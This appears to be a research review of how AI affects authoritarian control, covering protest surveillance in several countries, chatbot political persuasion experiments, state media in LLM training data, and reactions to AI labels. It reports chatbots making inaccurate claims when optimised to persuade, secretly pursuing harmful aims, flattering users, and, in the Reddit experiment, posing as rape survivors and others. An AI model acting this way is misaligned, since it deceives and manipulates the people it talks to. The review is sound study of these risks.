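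The effect of surveillance is also hard to measure because protests that never happened leave no trace. A city with no protests may have contented residents, frightened residents or all its organisers in prison. Surveillance may also be working in a city full of protests, since there might have been twice as many without it. The weather method in *AI-tocracy* compares how much unrest the same conditions produce in different places, so it can detect protests that surveillance prevented, though only on average and only for the kinds of unrest that reach the news.

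The number of protests is also a poor measure of how much danger the government is in. About 85 per cent of the cases the Monitor has recorded since 2022 concerned economic grievances. In the third quarter of 2026, workers led 44 per cent of the protests and homeowners 27 per cent. A builder who climbs onto a roof to demand his wages usually wants the authorities to make his employer pay, and may not want to overthrow them. Still, individual cases can spread. Since 2024 the Monitor has found at least 28 in which one person's suffering brought hundreds of people into the street, usually because they thought local officials had responded badly.

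### Iran

Iran used cameras to enforce a headscarf rule that a large part of its population rejected. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, aged 22, died in custody after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf, and months of protest followed. Security forces killed more than 500 people before the protests died down. In April 2023 the police announced that they would use cameras in public places to identify women who broke the dress code. Women received warnings by text message, and police impounded cars in which they had travelled uncovered. The authorities later added drones and an app called Nazer, which let approved members of the public report the number plates of cars carrying uncovered women.

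Many women kept uncovering their hair. By 2025 this was common in Tehran, and the government had put off a harsher hijab law, apparently because it feared more unrest. The cameras detected women breaking the rule, but there were too many for the police to punish them all. Each woman who walked past a camera without being stopped showed others that they could do the same.

Iran's January 2026 uprising grew out of a currency collapse that led shopkeepers in Tehran to close their shops on 28 December 2025. Within two weeks, protests had spread to every province and turned against the government. On 8 January the authorities cut off the internet. Over that night and the next, security forces fired live ammunition into crowds in many cities.

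Estimates of the death toll differ by more than a factor of ten. Iran's government reported 3,117 deaths. The Human Rights Activists News Agency, a US-based group that verifies individual cases, had confirmed about 7,000 by February and was still investigating others. *Time* quoted two Iranian health ministry officials who thought as many as 30,000 people might have died on 8 and 9 January alone. Iran International, a London-based opposition broadcaster, put the total at more than 36,500. A count of verified cases is bound to be too low when the internet is down and families are afraid to talk, while the highest figures depend on sources outsiders can't check.

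Even the government's figure makes this one of the deadliest suppressions of protest in recent decades. The cameras had done little to prevent the uprising, and the authorities lost much of the online activity they could have monitored when they cut off the internet. AI surveillance may have helped them more after the protests had subsided, when they made tens of thousands of arrests.

### Finding protesters afterwards in Russia and India

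Police who can identify protesters later don't have to arrest them in front of a crowd. In August 2019, for example, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, worked out who he was and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights, and accepted that the police had probably used face recognition.

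Moscow's police have since used the method on larger crowds. When supporters of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny marched in the city in April 2021, officers arrested relatively few people on the day, then traced others to their homes and workplaces. After Navalny's funeral in March 2024, they detained some of the mourners whom cameras had recorded. Delayed arrests avoid the scenes of violence that can bring more people onto the street. They also leave everyone who took part unsure whether they will be arrested.

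India's elected government now has similar tools. In May 2026 the authorities cancelled the results of the national medical entrance exam, which about 2.2 million students had taken, because someone had apparently leaked the paper. In June tens of thousands of students began demonstrating at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in Delhi, to demand that the education minister resign. *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) describes AI-enabled cameras along the surrounding streets, a surveillance tower in the middle of the site, and drones overhead. A police van with eight cameras compared faces with police databases in real time. At least one officer wore smart glasses.

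William Tharien, a 19-year-old who had taken the exam, told them he always felt watched. He said he saw police at a metro station detain students they recognised from footage, in some cases by a bag or the style of a mask. Tharien kept going to the protests, which lasted for weeks. Police also used tear gas, pellet guns and sticks against the crowds. His account shows that surveillance did not deter everyone, but not how many students stayed at home because they expected to be identified, or how many will avoid the next protest because police now have their faces on file.

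### Language models as analysts

Most of this evidence concerns systems that recognise faces or track phones. The few published cases involving language models come mainly from the companies that make them. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a suspected intelligence operation, based in China and aligned with the Chinese government, that had been misusing its Claude models since December 2025. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) treats the case as part of a wider use of AI to monitor people the authorities consider sensitive. Hong Kong also announced plans for an AI-powered "City Brain" in September 2026.

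In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to help write sales material and fix code for a tool that appeared to search Western social media for calls to protest about human rights in China. The tool seemed to run on other models.

Companies can detect such uses only when the work passes through their own services. A police force that runs a downloadable model on its own computers doesn't have to tell anyone, so the published cases probably give a poor idea of how common the practice is. They also contain no evidence about whether language models have prevented any protests.

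It can be hard to tell whether AI was involved. In late 2026 Chinese people in Melbourne set up a WeChat group to organise a vigil for a delivery rider who had died. At least three members said that police in China had contacted them or their parents. According to Human Rights in China, this raised concerns that WeChat had alerted the authorities. If it had, the alert could have come from a human moderator as easily as from software.

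### Whether AI helps new autocracies more

Carrozza and colleagues, writing for the Peace Research Institute Oslo in June 2026, argue that AI could help governments that are still becoming authoritarian more than it has helped established autocracies such as China, and that these governments can now buy surveillance systems as a package. They list Myanmar's military government, Indonesia, the Philippines and Sri Lanka among the interested buyers. Later governments may find such a system hard to remove once it is connected to the national identity database.

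Part of their evidence has weakened since they wrote. They cite the China Dissent Monitor for the claim that protest has kept rising as digital control has deepened, but its counts for the second and third quarters of 2026 were both lower than a year earlier. Censorship may explain the fall, but if so, changes in recording could also explain some of the earlier rise. Kevin Slaten, a co-author who leads the Monitor's research, has said that nobody knows how far its figures fall short of the true number. Rising protest is also compatible with effective surveillance, because unpaid wages and unfinished flats could have increased protest by more than surveillance reduced it.

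They also suggest that surveillance may erode trust in the institutions that use it, and that people with less trust are more likely to protest. This is possible, though many Chinese people tell survey researchers they approve of surveillance. It would also take a great deal of distrust to outweigh the effect of arresting organisers.

AI surveillance may help new autocracies more than old ones, because a government with little ability to watch its people has more to gain from its first system than China has from one more. But the research on China suggests that AI works best alongside other means of control. Face recognition reduced protest most where there were already many cameras, and using AI to monitor grid workers is useful only to a government that has them. A government without a disciplined police force may be able to use the software to identify many opponents but not get police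 to arrest them.

Courts, newspapers and elections may also limit what a buyer can do with surveillance technology. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025) found that technology the Chinese company Huawei supplied to other countries helped autocracies carry out digital repression but had no such effect in democracies. Carrozza and colleagues worry most about countries between the two, some of which still have judges who can rule against the police and voters who can remove the government. A leader who wants to stay in power there may benefit most from using AI surveillance against the few hundred lawyers, journalists and organisers who keep those institutions working, which is much easier than watching a whole population.

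## Experiments on how far AI can change political opinions

In Kuran's model, persuasion is the only use of AI that would make a government less prone to sudden collapse, because it reduces people's hostility instead of only suppressing it. Since 2024, researchers have run large experiments in which chatbots try to change people's political opinions. The chatbots usually succeed, and the newest ones do better than campaign advertisements. But most of the change fades within months, and nearly all the participants were volunteers in democracies.

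### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study. It collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged up to ten rounds of messages with a model trying to change their minds, and then rated the statement again. On average, their opinions moved about 9 points more than those of a control group. A conversation moved opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message from the same model.

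Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a 1.6-point increase in persuasiveness. Post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, probably the same size but with different post-training, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points.

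The researchers also trained models to persuade. They used records of earlier conversations to build a second model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. This method raised the effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to 9, as good as one version of GPT-4o, though it did much less for the leading commercial models. A government with no AI industry of its own could therefore build a fairly persuasive chatbot. But the training would require honest ratings from before and after each conversation, and people who fear their government may not give them.

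Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to people's moral values did worse than those given the plain instruction. Giving the model personal information, such as the participant's age, politics and reasons for holding a view, added only about 0.4 points. A ruler with a file on every citizen may therefore gain little by giving the files to a chatbot, though the researchers used only about a dozen facts per person, not years of private messages.

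The most persuasive models and instructions produced more factual claims. Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. The researchers set newer models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes, but the AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

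However, telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave seven models the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* study, which was to use information. This roughly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20 percentage points to 11, and made little difference on average across the models. Every model they compared directly with a campaign advertisement was more persuasive than the advertisement. Conversations raised support by 20 percentage points for letting immigrants without legal status pay lower college fees, compared with 13.5 for the advertisement, which lasted a minute at most.

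Researchers also disagree about whether conversation itself makes AI more persuasive. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (*PNAS*, 2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues had GPT-4 try to persuade Americans on immigration and schools. Some participants read one general message, some read a message tailored to them, and others had a six-turn conversation. Opinions moved by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly did better than the general message. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more, so its result on tailoring is compatible with the 0.4-point effect in the *Science* study.

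The results on conversation are harder to reconcile, because the *Science* study found an advantage of about 3 points, which Argyle and colleagues should have been able to detect. One possible reason for the difference is that their conversations contained less information. In one version, the chatbot offered no arguments and only asked questions to help people persuade themselves of a new view. The *Science* study was much larger and used newer models, so it is probably the better guide to what chatbots can do now.

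### Persuasion and accuracy

The methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Across the *Science* study, 81 per cent of the chatbots' claims were accurate. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 16 points on average and by 26 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

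Making false claims did not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. A more likely explanation is that a model that has to produce many claims runs out of true ones.

A government that wants to lie would still benefit, because people are bad at noticing false claims. In the contest with the debaters, the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the partner had lied. Participants also felt they had learned a lot as often from false claims as from true ones. But these claims were about public policy, which few people could check from their own experience during a chat.

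### Elections in three countries

*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports the results of a study by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, that tested chatbots during real election campaigns. Two months before the 2024 American presidential election, a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One that favoured Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The larger shift was about four times the effect of advertisements tested in earlier presidential elections. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

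According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), the effect also reached double digits in a Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelic drugs. The differences may reflect how much people already knew. By late 2024 most Americans had firm views on Trump, but probably few people in Massachusetts had thought much about psychedelics. If so, a government that has ruled for 20 years would find it easier to change people's minds about a new trade agreement than about itself.

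Lin's participants knew they were talking to an AI and, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), that it would try to persuade them. It is therefore unclear how well the results would carry over to ordinary life. Knowing this might have made participants more wary, but because they were paid, they also read the messages more carefully than most people would. An earlier experiment suggests that knowing one is talking to a machine makes little difference by itself. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), a chatbot told some people it was an AI and pretended to be human with others, and it was equally persuasive with both groups.

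### How long the effect lasts

In the *Science* study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and about a third remained in Lin's American experiment. The longest follow-up was in the contest with the debaters, where Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to almost nothing.

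None of these experiments tested the effect of repeating a message for years, as a government could. Suppose a state chatbot talks to each citizen once a month, each conversation moves opinion by 10 points, and 60 per cent of any accumulated shift fades before the next one. Opinion would eventually cycle between about 17 points above its starting level after each conversation and about 7 points above it just before the next. Twenty years of conversations would then shift opinion no further than the first few months. But if each conversation also left 2 points that never faded, the shift could become very large. The follow-up leaves unclear which case is closer to the truth, because it doesn't show whether the remaining 1.9 points were still fading.

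Repetition may also work differently on people who distrust the speaker. In a study described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, which did not involve AI, 845 people were repeatedly shown messages about climate change. People inclined to trust scientists became more supportive of action, while those less inclined to trust them found the messages increasingly tiring and became less supportive. If people react to governments the same way, repetition would make supporters more loyal but annoy the people a resented government most needs to win over.

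### From opinion to action

Changing what people think is different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required a name and an email address. In the second of two experiments, conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

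The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue, for example, was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, and got signatures mainly from people who did.

This could help a government's opponents more than the government. A resented government needs to change the minds of people who dislike it, and the effect fades with those people. Its opponents already have millions of people who agree with them and only need to get them to act. An opposition chatbot that helped people plan when and how to act might be dangerous to a ruler even if it changed nobody's opinion. But signing a petition in Britain takes a minute and carries almost no risk, so the experiment is weak evidence about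 whether a chatbot could persuade someone to face armed police. A government could also use the same method to get its own supporters to act, for example by reporting their neighbours.

### Reaching people who don't want to listen

Chen and colleagues distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it, because a chatbot can only persuade people who talk to it. In their experiments, older Claude models were about as persuasive as campaign videos among people who had agreed to take part. They then tried to find people who would talk to the chatbot outside a survey.

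They spent about $200 on advertisements on Meta's platforms, such as Facebook, and got 55 conversations. Including the cost of running the chatbot, each conversation cost $3.68. If one conversation in 20 gained a lasting supporter, as their survey experiment suggested, each persuaded voter cost about $74. Offering people a dollar to chat lowered this to $53, and using paid survey participants lowered it to $48. They estimated that conventional video advertisements cost $100 per persuaded voter.

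The comparison depends heavily on how much of each method's effect in a survey is assumed to carry over to real life. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts to estimate this share for advertisements and used the lowest answer, 1 per cent, rather than the median, 14 per cent. They assumed that the chatbot would lose none of its effect. Using 14 per cent for both would lower the cost per persuaded voter to about $7 for the advertisements and raise it to more than $500 for the unpaid chatbot conversations. There is some reason to discount the chatbot's effect, since the transcripts show that people who came from Meta were less willing to engage than the survey participants.

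Few people accepted the invitation, even for money. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid offer, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have focused too much on how strongly a message affects each person and too little on how many people it reaches.

A dictatorship, unlike a political campaign, can force people to talk to a chatbot. It could put one in every classroom, or require a conversation with one before people renew a licence. But it can't easily make them pay attention. Since 2019 many Chinese officials have had to earn points on an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas, and some have used software to collect the points for them. People forced to talk to a state chatbot could, in the same way, have another chatbot answer for them.

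### Influence through ordinary answers

Hundreds of millions of people consult chatbots every week, so a government that could influence the answers would already have an audience. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that governments already influence chatbots' answers without having to control the companies that make them. Models learn from text on the internet, and where a government controls the media, much of that text is propaganda.

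Their six studies begin with the training data. In CulturaX, a large public collection of text for training models, they found 3.1 million Chinese documents that closely matched material from state-coordinated media. These made up 1.6 per cent of all the Chinese documents, but as much as 24 per cent of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. They then gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed 3 to 10 per cent of the phrases correctly, which suggests that the models had learned from such material.

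The third study best shows cause and effect. The researchers took Llama 2, a downloadable model from Meta, and trained it further on state-coordinated media. When they asked in Chinese about Chinese politics, the model trained on as few as 6,400 of these documents gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80 per cent of the time. The further training must have caused the difference, since nothing else had changed. The effect also spread to other languages, especially those with similar writing systems. The 80 per cent figure measures how often the answers were more favourable to the government, not how much more favourable they were.

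Two further studies looked for the same pattern in commercial models, whose training data is secret. The researchers asked identical questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine people who did not know the original language of each answer judged the Chinese one more favourable in 75 per cent of comparisons. The pattern also held for questions that real users had asked. State media may explain this, but ordinary Chinese writers who admire the government, or are careful what they say about it, could also have contributed.

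The last study compared 37 countries that each have one dominant language. In countries with less media freedom, models answered more favourably about the government in the local language than in English. Waight and colleagues call this result correlational. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much their people write online. None of the six studies measured whether the answers changed anyone's opinion.

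State propaganda that ends up in the training data of foreign AI products avoids some of the problems that limit a chatbot built to persuade. It can reach people who haven't agreed to a political conversation, through products they may trust more than state television. A dictatorship's critics abroad could weaken the effect by publishing more in the same language, since their writing can end up in the training data too.

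### Chatbots built to censor

China also controls its own chatbots directly. Rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Under a technical standard from 2024, developers are to test their models on two sets of questions. A model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should. The second set includes questions about China's political system, so to pass, a model has to give acceptable answers about politics rather than avoid the subject altogether.

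Users can easily notice when an AI refuses to discuss a subject. When the Chinese company DeepSeek's app became popular abroad in January 2025, users found that it would not discuss the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square. Sometimes it began to answer a sensitive question and then deleted what it had written. A user who sees this learns that the subject is forbidden. DeepSeek let people download its model, and the American company Perplexity soon released a version retrained to answer such questions.

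A slanted answer is harder to notice than a refusal, and a state that allowed only approved chatbots could slant all of them in the same direction. People could then compare the answers only with their own experience and with foreign chatbots that the state had blocked.

### What a few points could do for a resented government

A shift of a few points would not make a hated government popular. Suppose people rate their government from 0 to 100, and the ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 20. About 84 per cent of people then rate it below 50. If AI raised everyone's rating by 2 points, roughly the effect that remained at the longest follow-up, 82 per cent would still rate it below 50. After a lasting rise of 10 points, 69 per cent would. The same 2-point rise matters much more where opinion is evenly divided. If the average rating were 50, it would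 reduce the share of people rating the government below 50 from 50 to 46 per cent, which could decide an election. AI persuasion may therefore be most useful to an elected leader who is trying to become a dictator.

A small shift in opinion could still prevent a particular revolt. In Kuran's group of ten people, the revolt began only because one woman's threshold fell from 20 per cent to 10. Slightly more goodwill towards the government might have kept her at home, and the seven people who followed her would have stayed there too. But they would have remained almost as hostile as before, and another bad encounter with an official could have set off the same revolt a month later.

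The experiments also measured opinions that are easier to change than resentment. Most asked about policies, and the *Science* study began with issues on which British opinion was not already lopsided. Argyle and colleagues found that people who moved towards their opponents' position on a policy did not usually come to respect those opponents more. Similarly, a chatbot might convince a farmer that a dam is necessary without making him forgive the officials who took his land to build it.

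A state with a monopoly on information would have a large advantage over the chatbots in these experiments because nobody could publicly contradict it. The British participants could still read newspapers, and some of the persuasive effect may have faded because they heard the other side again. Without rival sources, the effect might last longer. But people would still notice the price of bread or the arrest of a neighbour after the conversation ended.

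AI would probably be more persuasive about things that people can't check for themselves, such as life abroad, the chance that a protest will succeed, or how many other citizens support the government. A ruler could benefit from changing these beliefs even if people disliked him as much as before. If a woman asked her chatbot whether others were as angry as she was, and it convinced her they weren't, she would have less reason to join a protest. None of these experiments tested whether a chatbot can change such beliefs among people who distrust the government that controls it.

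## Experiments and surveys on resentment of manipulation and surveillance

Most people in the persuasion experiments had no particular reason to distrust the chatbot. A government that many people resent would have to persuade citizens who know who runs its chatbot and suspect its purpose. Some of them might stop believing it, while others might feel an urge to defy it.

### Disbelief and defiance

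In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the idea of reactance, the urge to resist attempts to limit one's freedom. Suppose a man is reaching for his umbrella when his father tells him, for the third time, to take it. He leaves it at home because he wants the decision to be his own, even though he expects rain.

Discounting means giving less weight to a source one distrusts. A woman who hears a dealer praise a used car won't take his word for it, but she isn't angry with him, since praising cars is his job. She would probably believe an independent mechanic who told her the same thing.

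Reactance is more dangerous to a ruler than discounting. If people discount his propaganda, it has little effect, but if it provokes reactance, they may move further from his position or look for ways to defy him. A messenger people trust could overcome discounting but might not prevent reactance, because even a trusted messenger can push too hard, as the father did. To avoid reactance, the ruler would have to leave people feeling that they had a choice, or keep them from noticing the pressure.

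### Warnings that a chatbot is biased

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested how people respond to a chatbot they believe favors the opposing political side. The study recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT then tried to talk each participant out of that view in a three-round conversation.

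Before the conversation, some participants read that the chatbot's training data favoured the party they opposed. Those given the strongest warning also read about political donations or statements by Sam Altman, head of the company that makes ChatGPT, and saw a photograph of him with a leading politician from that party.

Without a warning, participants' agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among those given the strongest warning, who had just read that the chatbot favoured their opponents, agreement still fell by 0.86 points, which is 28 per cent less. The warning made more difference to complete changes of mind. About 34 per cent of unwarned participants gave up the view altogether, compared with 22 per cent of those who saw the strongest warning.

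The warned participants wrote and argued more. If they had simply discounted what the chatbot told them, they might have written short replies and waited for the conversation to end. Their behavior looks like resistance, though they may have been defending their party rather than their freedom to think for themselves.

The chatbot had instructions to tell the truth, so the warning helped people keep their mistaken beliefs. A government could use the same method against its critics by telling citizens that foreign chatbots favour the country's enemies.

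In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more readily, whether the chatbot argued for or against a conspiracy theory. People who used AI often were harder to persuade. These are correlations, but they suggest that familiarity with chatbots doesn't necessarily make people more persuadable.

### Knowing that it is AI, and knowing what it wants

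Many proposed laws would require labels on AI-generated material. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans. Each person read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some people that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing.

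The messages raised support by nearly 10 points out of 100 on average. More than nine in ten people believed the label they saw, but the AI label had no detectable effect on persuasion. The margin of error rules out the AI label reducing persuasion by more than about 2 points compared with no label.

Labels can still change what people think of a message. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 2025) found that people judged online content less accurate when it carried an AI label. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought AI had written them. But people can shift towards an argument's conclusion even when they call the argument weak.

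In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested AI labels in live chatbot conversations with 1,500 British adults (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). A European Union rule requiring chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to AI was about to take effect. The chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. The label added almost no information, since at least 98 per cent of each group realised they had talked to a chatbot.

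A third group saw the same label and also read the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They thought of more counterarguments, rated the conversation as more manipulative and wanted harsher penalties for the campaign behind it. But their anger did not clearly rise and stayed near the bottom of the scale. Psychologists usually treat reactance as a combination of anger and counterarguing, so these people seem to have been more wary than defiant.

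Warning people about AI persuasion can make a chatbot less persuasive, even if the warning doesn't reveal the chatbot's instructions. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of 3,208 Americans that people can prompt AI to persuade or manipulate and that it may present information selectively. This warning reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 48 per cent. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no clear difference.

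By contrast, DiGiuseppe and Robison detected no effect when they told one group that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts, without saying in whose favour. People may be more suspicious of a motive than of an unintended flaw, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure.

The largest reduction in a chatbot's influence came from software that pointed out manipulation as it happened. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked a chatbot for advice while it secretly pursued a harmful aim. For some of them, the software highlighted tactics such as flattery and explained what the chatbot might be trying to achieve. The beliefs of people who had this software moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's aim. In an earlier trial, one user recalled "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know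 how".

Warnings did much less to counter flattery. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Those who saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong trusted it slightly less than those who didn't, but they were about as sure that they had been right and about as unwilling to make amends.

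A government might therefore do better with a chatbot that sympathises with people than with one that argues with them. No one knows whether someone who gets sympathy from a chatbot about a family quarrel would come to like the government that supplied it.

In all four experiments that measured a change of opinion after a warning, people still moved towards the chatbot's position on average, though some individuals may have moved away from it.

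### Disapproval before the conversation starts

People may object to AI persuasion even if it doesn't change their minds. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,800 people each in the United States and Britain. Participants named a political issue they cared about, then read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to talk to them. The researchers varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade them, and whether it would use a human or a chatbot.

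An open attempt to persuade and the use of AI each made the campaign less acceptable by roughly half a point. The open attempt to persuade raised the perceived threat to people's freedom by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, while using AI raised it by only 0.2 to 0.3. People seem to have objected to persuasion because it felt like pressure, and to the chatbot because they saw it as an improper way to conduct politics.

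Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that in the United States the combined penalty was roughly the sum of the two separate penalties. In Britain it was smaller than the sum on four of the six measures. They had expected each penalty to make the other worse, so that if each alone lowered a campaign's score by half a point, together they would lower it by more than one point.

This disapproval hardly affected whether people were willing to take part. Willingness was fairly low for every version, but using AI did not lower it in either country, and persuasive intent clearly lowered it only in Britain, by about a quarter of a point. A government that counted how many people used its chatbot could therefore miss how much they disliked it. But participants only imagined the conversation, and they opposed the campaign, so the results may not apply to a real conversation or to a campaign they agreed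 with.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to try to persuade people on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Users award a "delta" to replies they find convincing. They learned only afterwards that AI had been trying to persuade them.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that 17 per cent of the AI's standard replies earned a delta, compared with 3 per cent of human replies. When the AI also had another model's guesses about the person's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their old posts, the figure was 18 per cent. The comparison with humans favours the AI, because the system wrote 16 drafts of each reply and posted the best one, while the human figure includes replies that people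 wrote hastily.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the AI's replies and found that 43 per cent falsely claimed a personal identity or experience. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that some replies claimed to come from rape survivors, or from Black people who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers who ran the experiment also used a model to profile users, and falsely told it that those users had consented.

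The researchers reported that no one on the forum raised a concern that the accounts were AI. But the forum's rules forbid members from accusing one another of using AI, so some may have kept their suspicions to themselves.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) quotes the moderators' objection that people don't come to the forum "to discuss their views with AI or to be experimented upon". Reddit banned the accounts used in the experiment and said it would send the university formal legal demands.

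The university at first stood by its approval of the study, but Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the principal investigator received a warning. The university later promised stricter ethics reviews, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. In a statement quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the researchers said the study was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules.

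The backlash was quick and damaging, but it began only because the researchers told the forum's moderators what they had done. A state agency doing the same thing would have no reason to tell them. The forum's members could also complain to a company and a university that had reputations to protect, whereas people who discovered such a programme in a dictatorship might have nobody to complain to.

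### What Chinese people say about social credit

Surveys in China have found little open resentment of the government's social credit systems, which reward or punish people and companies based on behaviour such as whether they repay debts. Kostka (2019), in *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion*, surveyed 2,209 people in 2018 and found that 80 per cent approved of social credit and 1 per cent disapproved. Approval was especially high among people who were wealthy, well educated or living in cities.

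MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular* reports that 43 per cent of respondents lived in a place with a government pilot scheme, but only 11 per cent of those people knew that they were part of one. Most were more familiar with commercial schemes such as Sesame Credit.

Most of them, though, assumed that the intelligence services could see their data anyway, according to FES's *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?*. Three-quarters thought that Chinese society had a problem with trust and that social credit could help. People who have lost money to swindlers may care more about catching them than about what the police know.

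Xu, Kostka and Cao's *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022) tested whether people approved of China's social credit system partly because they didn't know how the government could use it against its critics. The researchers told some of 750 students in three regions about the system's potential for repression. This reduced support by 12 per cent, according to *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a summary by SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford University. Only 2.8 per cent of 650 state media reports about social credit included anything negative.

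Most of the support remained after the 12 per cent fall, and the students only had to answer a survey. But the result suggests that surveillance is less popular when people think about its victims. Digital repression usually affects few people and is easy to conceal, so most citizens may see only the benefits.

Some of the discontent may come from people the government depends on. SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?* describes research finding that Communist Party members and others with close ties to the state were less likely than other people to support the systems' surveillance and punishments. This may be because they face extra scrutiny but aren't powerful enough to escape it.

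### Measuring the opposition that people hide

People in a dictatorship may report high approval sincerely or out of fear. Hickel's *Support for government in China* collects several surveys in which about nine in ten people said they trusted the national government or were satisfied with it. If some respondents hid their real views, which is called preference falsification, these figures are too high, but an ordinary survey can't show by how much.

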